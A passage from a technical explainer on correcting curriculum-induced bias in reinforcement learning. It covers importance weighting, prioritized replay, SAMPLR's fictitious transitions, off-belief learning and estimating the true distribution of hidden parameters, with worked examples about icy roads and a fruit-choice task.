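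Their main test was a version of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. In 1 per cent of episodes, the landscape was shifted to the right, which changes when the car should reverse, and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. In one experiment, the agent could tell which kind of episode it was in. In another it could not, so the shift was a hidden parameter and the agent needed a single policy that balanced the two cases.

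OFFER did far better than an ordinary policy-gradient method in both experiments, averaged over 48 runs. When the agent could recognise the shift, the ordinary method improved on normal episodes, but its overall result hardly changed because the rare episodes dominated the total penalty. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes to about 80 per cent when the agent could recognise them and about 90 per cent when it could not. It also did better in a version with four adjustable variables, where the rare event needed two triggers. In another test, a simulated robot arm occasionally had a wall nearby. The arm learned to avoid the wall when trained with OFFER, while the ordinary method failed to solve the task.

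These results show why the effective sample size can mislead. If 80 per cent of training episodes are rare ones, the weights are 0.0125 for rare episodes and 4.95 for normal ones, and the effective sample size is only 20 per cent of the number of episodes. But if penalties in the two kinds of episode differed only by the factor of 1,000, the rare episodes would account for 91 per cent of the expected penalty. Most of what the agent needs to learn is in those episodes, so sampling them more often reduces the noise in estimating that penalty. *FIRE* (2022) applies a similar idea to computer networks by simulating server failures more often than they occur and weighting each transition by the ratio of the true to the simulated probability.

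OFFER needs an explicit formula for the proposal distribution, which PLR⊥'s changing store of levels provides only indirectly. OFFER's policies for mountain car were also much simpler than a deep neural network. As Jiang and colleagues point out, OFFER maximises expected return in one environment setting and does not seek a policy that is robust across all settings.

### The correction in prioritized experience replay

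Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a buffer of past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and train on them repeatedly. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replayed transitions with large prediction errors more often. This speeds up learning but changes the frequencies the agent learns from, so they added a weight for each transition i:

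wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

N is the number of transitions in the buffer and P(i) is the probability of replaying transition i. At β = 1, this is an ordinary importance weight with the uniform distribution 1/N as its target. Smaller values of β correct only part of the bias. The algorithm then divides all weights by the largest one, so they never enlarge an update.

Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the version, and raised it steadily to 1 by the end of training. They reasoned that a small bias does little harm early on, when the policy and its predictions are changing anyway. Their method, combined with a smaller learning rate, raised the median score on 57 Atari games from 111 to 128 per cent, where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weights for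 training language models.

A partial correction is riskier for a hidden parameter. In the example with half the training days icy, β = 0.4 would leave the agent with an effective ice rate of about 25 per cent, when the true rate is about 6 per cent. If the best action changes at a rate between the two, the agent practises the wrong action until late in training. A designer who uses this schedule against CICS should probably bring β to 1 well before the end.

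Even at β = 1, the correction only recovers uniform sampling from the buffer. If a curriculum chose the levels that produced the transitions, those samples still follow the curriculum's distribution over levels. Recovering the true distribution also requires the ratio P̄(θ′) / P(θ′).

*Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) describes a closer parallel to CICS. When the same action in the same state can have different outcomes, prioritized replay selects the surprising ones too often, just as a curriculum can select too many icy tracks. One of the paper's remedies resembles naive grounding. It uses the priorities to choose a state and action, then picks one of the recorded outcomes for that pair uniformly at random. The others average the learning targets over those outcomes or sample from a model of them.

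In small environments with rare, extreme outcomes, these methods learned more efficiently than ordinary prioritized replay, although careful tuning of ordinary prioritized replay narrowed some of the gaps. In simplified Atari games, the agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so a neural network grouped similar states. Random resampling then reduced the damage from extreme rewards in four of five games. This kind of resampling still emphasizes useful situations and restores the frequency of outcomes within each, but only to their frequency in the buffer.

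### Do the weights still work in large neural networks?

The derivation shows that weights give the right average, but a large network may be able to fit every training example without trading one off against another. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting either class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights made no visible difference. Networks with different weights agreed on 82 per cent of test images, while networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed on 78 per cent.

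They found that the effect of weighting also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples from one class changed the network's predictions even when weighting could not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats the image experiment and reports that the differences disappeared after about 230 passes.

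The usual explanation is that a flexible network can eventually classify every training image correctly, after which further training mainly moves the boundary between the classes away from the closest examples on either side. The boundary's final position therefore depends on where those examples are, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formalizes this account.

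Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, as a curriculum's would. In a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss, gradient descent from a given starting point can reach only one exact fit, so the weights affect the course of training but not the final model. They proved that very wide neural networks behave almost the same way. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

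*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) instead attributes the failure of importance weighting to the standard classification losses, whose penalty falls exponentially as the network becomes more confident. In the paper's theory and experiments, losses that fall more slowly restored the effect of the weights. The choice of loss cannot fully explain the failure, since Zhai and colleagues also found it with squared error, but they too suggest new loss functions as a possible solution.

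In practice, training often stops before the effect of weighting has disappeared. Byrd and Lipton's language model took more than 100 passes over the data to settle, while people typically train such models for three or four. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) used two common classes of handwritten digits and two that were ten times rarer. Weighted training separated all four classes by about step 70, while unweighted training began to separate the two rare ones only around step 183. In their simplified model, both kinds of training end at the same solution.

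Weights can also have a large effect when the network cannot fit everything. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, one eighth of them mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics, with the same data, raised the model's score on a test of school mathematics from 27.7 to 38.6 per cent and slightly improved its general knowledge. The weights were not chosen to correct towards a true distribution, but the result rules out any general claim that weights have no effect on large networks. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods which re-estimate the weights during training perform well with deep networks on large datasets.

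Hidden parameters should be a favourable case for reweighting. After the same history, the apple is correct in some episodes and the banana in others. No network can fit both, so the episode weights determine the compromise. But this holds only if the agent cannot memorise the levels. In the black-ice experiment, PLR⊥'s store held 500 tracks, each with its own fixed ice. An agent that recognised a track could learn where its ice was, and the odds of ice would then no longer matter during training.

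In a parallel case, Byrd and Lipton gave 5 per cent of the training images the wrong label so that no rule could classify every image correctly, but the network memorised the exceptions and the weights still had little effect. Naive grounding avoids this memorisation because the ice changes on every visit. A designer who uses weights can check whether they are working by training a second agent with deliberately different weights. If the two agents behave alike on new levels where the weights should change the best action, the weights are not working.

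### What each method optimises

For the example with one icy day in sixteen, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Icy share of training episodes | Icy share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected curriculum | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Naive grounding | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Importance weighting | 1/2 | 1/16 |

Naive grounding and importance weighting restore the same average over the true distribution of θ′. With weighting, the agent sees eight times as many icy days, but each counts for an eighth as much. This gives a more reliable estimate of how to drive on ice without increasing the total weight on icy days. A history that occurs in one in 10,000 real episodes, such as three skids in a row, still gets only about a ten-thousandth of the weight. With unlimited training, an agent could perfect its response to each history separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so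 training may worsen its response to a rare history for a small improvement on a common one.

In principle, a designer could weight each step by the ratio of the true posterior over the hidden parameters to the curriculum's posterior, P̄(θ′ | τ) / P(θ′ | τ). Once a car has slipped on a tile, for example, both posteriors assign probability 1 to that tile being slippery, so the ratio for it is 1 and the practice counts in full. This weighting requires both posteriors at every step. SAMPLR needs only the true posterior, because it draws hidden parameters from that posterior and uses them to simulate the next step as a fictitious transition.

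For most tasks, naive grounding is the better starting point. It needs only samples from the true distribution, such as days picked at random from weather records, and it uses no ratios that could become extreme. It is enough if the hidden parameter affects only the final reward, or if the parameter's important values occur often enough naturally for the agent to practise on them.

Importance weighting is more useful when the simulator cannot separate the hidden parameter from the rest of the level, or when rare events dominate the expected return, as in OFFER's tasks. It works best when the hidden parameter has only a few values, all of them occur regularly in training, and the designer knows their probabilities under both distributions. If the agent must also perform well in rare conditions that hardly affect the average return, such as a road that is 40 per cent ice, neither method gives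 those conditions enough influence on the policy.

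## Correcting each training step with simulated outcomes

SAMPLR lets the teacher fill a track with ice but still trains the driver on the true odds of ice. The car drives on the icy track, so the driver can practise what to do after, for example, slipping on twelve of the first twenty tiles. In the black-ice simulator's true distribution, only about one track in 6,600 has that much ice on its first twenty tiles. The algorithm judges the driver's next action by trying it on a copy of the track, where the tiles ahead have as much ice as one should expect in real use after such a start, rather than by what happens on the teacher's track.

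Jiang and colleagues express this as an average over histories:

Ū_D(π) = E_{τ∼D} [ V̄(π | τ) ], with V̄(π | τ) = E_{θ′∼P̄(θ′|τ)} [ Ṽ(π | τ, θ′) ]

D is the distribution of histories in training, which depends on the teacher's levels and the agent's behaviour. As before, V̄(π | τ) is the expected return of policy π after history τ at the true rates. The curriculum affects only D, and so only how often the agent practises each history. If every level came from the true distribution, D would match the distribution of histories in real use, and the objective would be the average return in real use.

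Importance weighting also corrects the odds, but it reduces the weight of rare histories to match their true frequency. Under SAMPLR, if the teacher makes a one-in-10,000 history occur in one in ten episodes, the agent's decisions after that history get a thousand times more weight in training than under the true distribution.

### One training step

SAMPLR runs two simulators. The main simulator contains the level that the teacher chose, and the fictitious simulator is a copy for trying out single steps. On a replayed level, each step works as follows:

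1. Copy the physics state of the main simulator, such as the car's position and speed, into the fictitious simulator. The visible parameters, such as the shape of the track, are the same in both.
2. Draw the hidden parameters θ′ from the true posterior P̄(θ′ | τ) and put them into the fictitious simulator. This gives the fictitious state s′ₜ.
3. Let the agent choose an action aₜ from its policy, given the real history τ.
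4. Apply aₜ in the fictitious simulator and record the reward r′ₜ and the next state s′ₜ₊₁. This is the fictitious transition.
5. Compute the prediction error δₜ from the fictitious transition.
6. Apply aₜ in the main simulator too, and add the real observation to the history. Discard the fictitious state and return to step 1.

The algorithm uses the errors from step 5 to update the policy, the value function and the level's score. Each fictitious branch lasts only one step, so the agent's history always comes from the teacher's level.

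In the fruit task, an agent that eats the banana on an apple level would get a reward of 0 from the main simulator. The history contains no clue to the correct fruit, so the fictitious simulator draws it at the true rate, and the banana gives a reward of 10 about 30% of the time. The average reward is therefore 3.0 for the banana, compared with 2.1 for the apple, whichever fruit the teacher chose.

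### The prediction error

The error in step 5, usually called the temporal-difference error, has the same standard form as in PLR⊥'s positive value loss, but uses the fictitious reward and next observation:

δₜ = r′ₜ + γV(τ′ₜ₊₁) − V(τₜ)

Here τ′ₜ₊₁ is the history extended by the action and the fictitious next observation. If the fictitious step ends the episode, V(τ′ₜ₊₁) is 0.

Jiang and colleagues print the formula as r′ₜ + V(s′ₜ) − V(s′ₜ₊₁), which omits the discount factor γ and swaps the two values. Jiang's 2023 thesis repeats the formula, but an earlier chapter gives the standard form, so this is almost certainly a misprint. Using the formula as printed would spoil the training. For example, if the agent predicts a return of 5, receives a reward of 1 and then predicts 6, the correct error at γ = 0.99 is 1.94, but the printed formula gives 0.

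The experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how far each update can move the policy. It estimates how much better an action was by adding up the errors that follow it:

Âₜ = Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ δₜ₊ₖ

This sum can reintroduce some of the curriculum's bias. The error δₜ comes from the true posterior, but δₜ₊₁ starts from a history that the main simulator produced on the teacher's track. If the value function is accurate, δₜ₊₁ averages zero after every history, so the frequency of each history does not matter. Until then, the later errors correct the value function in proportion to how often each history occurs under the curriculum. Setting λ = 0 removes this bias but makes the agent rely entirely on its own predictions beyond the next step. Jiang and colleagues used λ = 0.9 for driving and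 0.95 for the fruit task.

### Details that affect an implementation

In the main text of the 2022 paper, the agent chooses its action from the history τ or the current real observation, but in the appendix it chooses from the fictitious state s′ₜ. For the driver, this makes no difference, because the ice is invisible and both simulators produce the same image. But if the policy received the complete fictitious state, including the ice, the agent would learn to brake for ice that it cannot see in real use. The policy and the value function should receive only what the agent can observe.

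If the network has memory, the program has to calculate V(τ′ₜ₊₁) by feeding the fictitious observation into a copy of that memory and then deleting the copy. Otherwise the agent's memory would include skids that never happened on its track.

The teacher's scores also come from fictitious transitions. In the fruit task, this gives apple and banana levels the same average score when the agent behaves alike on both, so the scores don't favor either. The published pseudocode is unclear about new levels because it collects an ordinary episode but computes the score from a fictitious one. Running the fictitious simulator on new levels too, without updating the policy, would keep their scores comparable with those of replayed levels.

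### Calculating the odds of ice

The belief model is the part of SAMPLR that draws fictitious states from the true posterior. For black ice, the calculation is short. Each track has an ice rate q from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, and each tile then has ice independently with probability q. A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean α/(α + β), and updating it only takes counting. After N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, the posterior for q is

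Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋)

If 12 of the first 20 tiles were icy, the distribution over q is Beta(13, 23), with mean 13/36, or about 36 per cent. The belief model draws a value of q from this distribution and lays ice on each unvisited tile with that probability. Visited tiles stay as they were. On average, about 36 per cent of the unvisited tiles are therefore icy, even if the teacher's track has 60 per cent ice.

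The lower figure is correct for real use. Very icy roads are so rare that a road with 12 icy tiles in 20 is more likely to be a moderately icy one with an unusually bad start. As the evidence grows, the estimate approaches the track's actual rate. The table shows the estimates for a car on a track where exactly 60 per cent of the tiles so far had ice, along with those an agent would make if trained on ice rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

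| Tiles visited | Icy tiles | Ice expected ahead, true prior | Ice expected ahead, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 19% | 57% |
| 20 | 12 | 36% | 59% |
| 100 | 60 | 53% | 60% |

Applying the earlier returns for fast and slow driving to a single bend shows the effect on behaviour. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry tile and −40 on ice, while driving slowly earns 6 on a dry tile and 2 on ice. Driving fast is better when the chance of ice is below 2/23, or 8.7 per cent. A driver with the true prior takes the first bend fast. If the first tile is icy, the chance of ice rises to 12 per cent and the driver slows down, then speeds up again after seven dry tiles in a row. A driver with the uniform prior would not take a bend fast until after ten dry tiles.

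The belief model must use only information that the agent's history reveals. Jiang and colleagues read the number of icy tiles directly from the simulator, reasoning that the history shows how much ice the car has met. This is reasonable if the agent always detects a slip, but the car might coast over 12 icy tiles without steering or braking, and the agent would detect nothing. The estimate based on the simulator's count would still be 36 per cent ice ahead, although the agent's experience fits an ordinary dry road. Since such hidden ice is more common on the teacher's tracks than in reality, using the count would bring the curriculum's odds back into training. The same problem arises with anything in the copied physics state that depends on θ′ and that the agent could not have inferred.

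### Where the idea came from

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced fictitious transitions because agents that train together often invent arbitrary conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. A pair may come to use the hint "this card is green" to mean "play this card". A partner from a different training run doesn't know this convention, so the team fails.

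In off-belief learning, an agent interprets all past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, such as choosing at random. It assumes that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on:

V^{π₀→π₁}(τⁱ) = E_{τ∼B_{π₀}(τⁱ)} [ V^{π₁}(τ) ]

τⁱ is what player i has observed, and τ is a complete history, including the hidden cards. B_{π₀} gives the probability of each complete history if everyone had played π₀ so far. A random player's hint that a card is green still proves that it is green, but the choice of that hint over another means nothing.

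Hu and colleagues train such an agent by letting the agents play normally, because playing randomly up to each decision seldom reaches the situations that matter. At each decision, the algorithm draws a fictitious state from the belief model, applies the chosen action there and simulates play up to the agent's next turn. The agent can take the same action in the real and fictitious states because it observes the same thing in both.

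Hu and colleagues tested the method in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Agents trained in the usual way used the light as a code. When agents from different runs played together, about half the pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10. The off-belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 with any partner. In two-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, off-belief agents with a random π₀ averaged 20.92 with themselves and 20.85 with partners from other runs.

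Jiang and colleagues treat the teacher as another player who acts only before the episode, by setting up the level. An agent trained with PLR⊥ learns which hidden values this teacher tends to choose, much as a Hanabi agent learns its partner's code. SAMPLR's belief model instead assumes that the teacher drew the hidden values from P̄. Unlike a random π₀, which is deliberately unrealistic, P̄ is meant to describe the real world and can be wrong.

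Hu and colleagues also explain why a simpler solution fails. If an agent receives the correct beliefs as an extra input but still trains on real transitions, it develops conventions anyway, and the input loses its meaning. Similarly, suppose a display correctly showed "36 per cent ice ahead" while a driver trained on the teacher's tracks. If those tracks usually had 60 per cent ice when the display read 36, the driver would learn to treat 36 as 60.

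### Optimal decisions after each history

Jiang and colleagues prove two results about SAMPLR. The first, Remark 1, is that a policy that maximises Ū_D is optimal for the true distribution after every history in the support of D. The proof relies on the policy being able to respond to each history separately. The objective is then a weighted sum of independent decisions, and the best policy makes each one as well as possible, so the teacher can change the weights without changing the best policy.

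But if a decision has a weight of zero, the objective ignores it. The proof therefore requires training to include every history that matters in use, which is stricter than including every hidden value. An agent that always enters bends at full speed never practises what to do after braking early, even on tracks with the right ice conditions. Random exploration helps, but it usually declines as training goes on.

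The policy must also be able to use its history. The fruit agent's network includes an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next. Jiang and colleagues describe no LSTM in the driving network, so its input is a single image of the car and the track, with a dashboard that shows the latest action and return. This network cannot distinguish a drive with twelve slips from one with none, so it must use one speed for both.

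Suppose half the training steps follow 12 icy tiles in 20 and the other half follow 20 dry tiles. The chance of ice on the next tile is 36 per cent after the icy tiles and 3 per cent after the dry ones, so a driver without memory learns to expect 19 per cent. The average in real use is 6 per cent, so this driver would be too cautious even if the belief model had sampled every fictitious step correctly. Similarly, the value function cannot lower its prediction after a fictitious slip that the image does not show. SAMPLR still did as well as naive grounding in the driving tests at the true ice rates, so the effect may have been small there, but a new implementation should include memory.

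Remark 1 applies to the policy that maximises the objective, which PPO may not find. When the network has limited capacity, the weights in D still influence which histories the agent handles well.

### The guarantee for every level

The second result, Theorem 1, is about policies that are only nearly optimal. Let Ū_θ(π) be the average of V̄(π | τ) over the histories that π produces on level θ. Jiang and colleagues call a policy π robustly ε-Bayes-optimal if

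Ū_θ(π) ≥ Ū_θ(π′) − ε

for every other policy π′ and every level θ that the true distribution can produce. Ordinary ε-Bayes-optimality requires this only on average over all levels. A policy could then fall short by 100ε on one level in a hundred, as long as it was perfect on the rest.

According to the theorem, a policy is robustly ε-Bayes-optimal if it is within ε of the best on the levels where its regret is highest. The proof is one line:

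Ū_θ(π̄*) − Ū_θ(π*) ≤ Ū_D̂(π̄*) − Ū_D̂(π*) ≤ ε

π̄* is the best policy for the true distribution, π* is the trained policy, and D̂ is the distribution of histories on the levels the teacher selects. We can call the difference on the left the grounded gap of level θ. The inequality on the right is the theorem's assumption. The one on the left holds if the teacher has found the levels with the largest grounded gap, because the gap on any other level is then no larger.

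A teacher that maximises ordinary regret may not find those levels. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best policy for the individual level, which in effect knows the hidden parameters. The grounded gap compares it with the best policy that has to guess them. Suppose the agent always eats the banana, which is the best choice at the true rate, and the designer adds a fully visible maze with a reward of 2 that the agent cannot solve yet.

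| Level | Ordinary regret | Grounded gap |
|---|---|---|
| Apple level | 3 | 0 |
| Banana level | 0 | 0 |
| Unsolved maze | 2 | 2 |

A teacher that maximises ordinary regret keeps choosing apple levels, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The agent is optimal on those histories, so ε is 0. But its gap on the maze is 2, so the inequality on the left would require 2 ≤ 0. A teacher that maximised the grounded gap would choose the maze. The shared-support objection applies here because a teacher that keeps choosing levels with irreducible regret can stop choosing the levels the proof depends on.

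The proof also changes which histories it averages over. The expression on the left evaluates each policy on its own histories, while the one in the middle evaluates both on the trained policy's histories. For example, an agent's first move might shut it out of a reward of 10 that a better policy would collect at the end of a 100-step episode. After that move, no policy could earn anything, so the gap is 10 at the first step and 0 at the other 99. The average gap over the agent's own histories is only 0.1, although the agent has lost the entire reward. The theorem therefore needs a further condition to rule out such cases when ε is above zero.

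In practice, SAMPLR's teacher uses positive value loss, which differs from both ordinary regret and the grounded gap. At the moment of eating, the banana-eating agent predicts 3 and gets 10 in three fictitious draws out of ten, so its average score is 2.1 although its grounded gap is 0. The unsolved maze scores 0 if the agent always fails and expects to fail. One possible improvement is to make several draws from the posterior after each history, average their errors, and only then discard negative values. With 20 draws, the banana-eater's average score falls to about 0.4. This takes more simulation, and the maze still scores 0.

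### What "robustly Bayes-optimal" does not promise

Always eating the banana is robustly Bayes-optimal with ε = 0, because the agent cannot tell apple levels from banana levels and the banana is the better choice at the true odds. The policy earns nothing on apple levels. The definition allows bad outcomes on individual levels because it only requires a good decision given what the agent knows.

Jiang and colleagues also write that SAMPLR, like PLR⊥, minimises worst-case regret. That can hold only for the grounded gap. Always eating the banana has a worst-case ordinary regret of 3, while the minimax regret policy has 2.31.

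In the driving example, the agent takes the first bend fast even on a track that is entirely ice, because before the first slip the chance of ice is only 6 per cent. It loses 40 on that track as a result. SAMPLR makes the agent only as cautious as maximizing expected reward requires. A designer who finds this loss unacceptable has to change the reward or impose a separate safety limit. With these figures, the agent would take the first bend slowly if the loss from driving fast on ice were more than 58.

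### Requirements

The simulator must copy its exact state in the middle of an episode, so being able to restart a level is not enough. Jiang and colleagues argue that most reinforcement learning simulators can do this or can easily be adapted to. A learned model of the environment could be used instead, but they left that to future work. They used a perfect copy as their fictitious simulator to separate the effect of the correction from errors in a learned model, so their results do not show how much such errors would matter.

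The designer must also know P̄(θ′), either from the rules of the task, as in a game of chance, or by estimating it from data, which introduces other problems.

The belief model has to turn the prior P̄(θ′) into a posterior for any history. Counting is enough for independent icy tiles, but most hidden parameters have no method that simple. Jiang and colleagues suggest training a network to predict θ′ from histories. Hu and colleagues did something similar for Hanabi, training a recurrent network to predict a player's hidden cards one at a time, from oldest to newest.

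If this network learns to predict θ′ from replayed levels, it also learns how often the teacher chose each value, so it gives the curriculum's posterior and SAMPLR corrects nothing. New levels are a better source if the generator draws them from P̄, because the teacher has not yet selected among them. But a history with 12 icy tiles in 20 would occur in only about one in 6,600 of these episodes, so the network would be least reliable on the histories that the curriculum is meant to let the agent practise. The network could instead learn the likelihood, which is the probability of a history for each value of θ′, and the designer could multiply this by P̄(θ′). The likelihood does not depend on how often levels occur, so the designer can train the network on as many icy tracks as needed.

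An exact calculation avoids these errors when it is possible. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used off-belief learning with exact belief models for this reason.

### Computing cost

In the driving experiment, SAMPLR took 42 hours to train for 5 million steps, while DR, PLR⊥ and naive grounding took about 24 hours on the same type of hardware. Jiang and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of steps. Naive grounding could have trained for about 8.75 million steps in 42 hours, so a designer with a fixed computing budget would also need a comparison at equal training time.

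The amount of extra computation depends on how much compute the simulator uses, because each fictitious transition requires copying the state and simulating a step. The designer can avoid most of this computation by skipping the fictitious simulator wherever θ′ cannot affect the next reward or observation. In the fruit task, that means every step except eating.

### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of SAMPLR. Jiang presents the same experiments in the 2023 thesis and suggests that fictitious transitions would work with nearly any automatic curriculum, but does not test this. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the method. A recent benchmark on four-legged robots, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), compares DR, PLR⊥ and several other curricula, but its results table does not include SAMPLR.

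Off-belief learning has been used more. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) studies conventions with the Hanabi agents that Hu and colleagues released. This use supports the general technique of training on fictitious transitions. However, the evidence that the technique corrects curriculum-induced covariate shift comes from one research group and two simulated tasks, and only the driving task tests it separately from naive grounding.

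## Estimating the true distribution from limited data

Naive grounding, importance weighting and SAMPLR all need the true distribution P̄. Jiang writes that curriculum designers can often safely assume access to the true parameters. This assumption is reasonable for a game of chance but less so for a robot. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *GACL* that nobody knows the full distribution of the places where a robot will work, and that designers see only a limited sample of them.

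With a limited sample of levels from the true distribution, a designer can count how often each hidden value occurs, train a generator to imitate the sampled levels, or mix those levels into the curriculum. Counting estimates the odds of each value directly. The other two methods mainly keep the training levels realistic, which doesn't guarantee that they give the agent the right odds.

### Counting hidden values

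In the fruit task, the apple is correct on 70 per cent of real levels, and eating it is the better choice only if that rate is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true rate and inspects 20 random real levels. If the apple is correct on 16 of them, the estimate is 0.8, which is above the threshold. Naive grounding then trains the agent at this rate, so the agent learns to eat apples and earns an average of 2.1 on real levels instead of 3.0. Importance weights and SAMPLR would lead to the same mistake, because they also use the estimate as their target.

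A sample this misleading is not unusual:

| Real levels counted | Chance that the estimate is above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 20 | 24% |
| 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 200 | 2% |

The designer can notice the danger without knowing the true rate. For 16 apples in 20 levels, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, which includes rates on both sides of the threshold. As a rough guide, the true rate q is two standard errors from the threshold when the sample has 4q(1 − q)/d² levels, where d is the distance from q to the threshold. That is about 175 levels at q = 0.7 but only 14 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.76 it is about 8,600, but the designer has less reason to collect that many, since the wrong fruit would lose only 0.12 per level.

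These figures assume independent observations, but icy tiles tend to cluster because some tracks have much more ice than others. With the black-ice simulator's Beta(1, 15) distribution of ice rates, 100 tiles from one track give only about as much information about the overall rate as 15 tiles from 15 different tracks. A designer with a fixed budget should therefore sample a few tiles from each of many tracks.

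Rare conditions may not appear in the sample. If a designer checks 50 roads and finds no ice, the true share of icy roads could still be as high as 6 per cent. An estimate of zero would remove ice from the target distribution, so the agent would get no training for it. A common remedy is to add one imaginary icy road and one imaginary ice-free road to the counts, which gives an estimate of 1/52, or about 2 per cent. This estimate depends on how many imaginary roads the designer adds, so it is worth checking whether the best action changes between 0 and 6 per cent.

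### Estimating the spread

A designer who estimates the average perfectly can still train the wrong behaviour. Suppose the designer knows that one tile in sixteen has ice and programs the simulator to ice each tile independently at that rate. A slip on these tracks gives no information about the tiles ahead, so the driver learns to expect 6 per cent ice however many times it slips. If ice rates really vary between tracks as in Beta(1, 15), the driver should slow down after the first slip, as in the earlier example, but it won't have learned to do so.

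To find this pattern, the designer needs a log that shows which tiles belong to the same track. Under Beta(1, 15), both tiles in a given pair are icy on one track in 136, but if tiles were icy independently of each other, it would be one in 256. The designer cannot distinguish the two cases from a log that contains only the total number of icy tiles. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulations that learning more about a prior than its average, such as its variance, improved later decisions. They add that estimating a prior may be much harder in partially observable tasks than in the simpler choice problems they studied.

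### Several parameters at once

Counting works for a parameter with a few possible values. For continuous parameters, such as friction or the weight of a load, *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each sampled value and averages the curves. The agent then trains on tasks drawn from this smooth estimate. Some curves may extend to impossible values, such as negative friction, but Rimon and colleagues show that the designer can cut off those parts without losing the guarantee.

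They also limit the damage from a wrong estimate. If f is the true distribution, f̂ the estimate and the agent plays optimally for f̂, then its average loss is at most

2 · C_max · T · ‖f − f̂‖₁

C_max is the largest cost of a single step, T is the number of steps, and ‖f − f̂‖₁ is the total absolute difference between the two distributions. In the fruit task, an estimate of 0.8 instead of 0.7 gives a total difference of 0.2 and a limit of 4 for the choice of fruit, while the actual loss is 0.9. The limit is loose, but it covers agents that switch abruptly at a threshold. Simchowitz and colleagues' result for Thompson sampling does not cover such agents.

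The number of samples needed is a bigger obstacle. In Rimon and colleagues' analysis, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of sampled tasks, d is the number of parameters and α, at most 1, describes how smooth the distribution is. At α = 1, halving the error takes roughly 8 times as many tasks with one parameter and 4,096 times as many with ten.

Structure in the data can reduce the number of samples needed. If a few underlying quantities determine most of the parameters, the designer can estimate the distribution of those quantities instead. *MAMBA* (2024) considers tasks made up of separate sub-tasks and estimates a distribution for each one, so the number of samples no longer grows exponentially with the total number of parameters. But separate estimates lose any connection between the sub-tasks. If a designer estimated rain and ice separately,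 the driver would see the right amount of each but would not learn whether rain makes ice more or less likely.

### Generating more levels from a sample

If the designer has complete levels, the simplest option is to train on them directly. The agent may then memorise them, including their hidden parameters, instead of learning to act under uncertainty. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) measured this memorisation on the Procgen video games, with 200 training levels per game. A simple classifier could identify the level from the agent's internal activity 49 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent by guessing.

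Replaying levels with a high value loss reduced this to 35 per cent. Garcin and colleagues argue that this happens because an agent can predict its return perfectly on every level only if it recognises the levels. A low prediction error can therefore indicate memorisation, and replaying high-error levels avoids the levels where the error is low.

More levels would also help, but invented ones may not resemble reality. DRED, short for data-regularised environment design, learns to produce new levels from a sample of real ones. Its generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a level into a probability distribution over short numerical codes, and the decoder turns a code back into a level. In the main experiment, the method worked as follows:

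1. Train the VAE on 512 real levels, and put the same levels into the level store.
2. Pick two of the real levels at random and encode both. Choose points between the two encodings, and decode a code from each point into a new level.
3. Let the agent play each new level without updating its policy. Keep the level if the agent solves it at least once and its score is higher than that of the lowest-scoring generated level in the store.
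4. Replay levels from the store, and update the policy only on these. The score is the absolute value loss, as in the original PLR.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, gradually admitting more generated levels into training.

The replay probabilities control the last step:

P_replay = (1 − ρ) · [(1 − η) · P_real + η · P_all] + ρ · P_age

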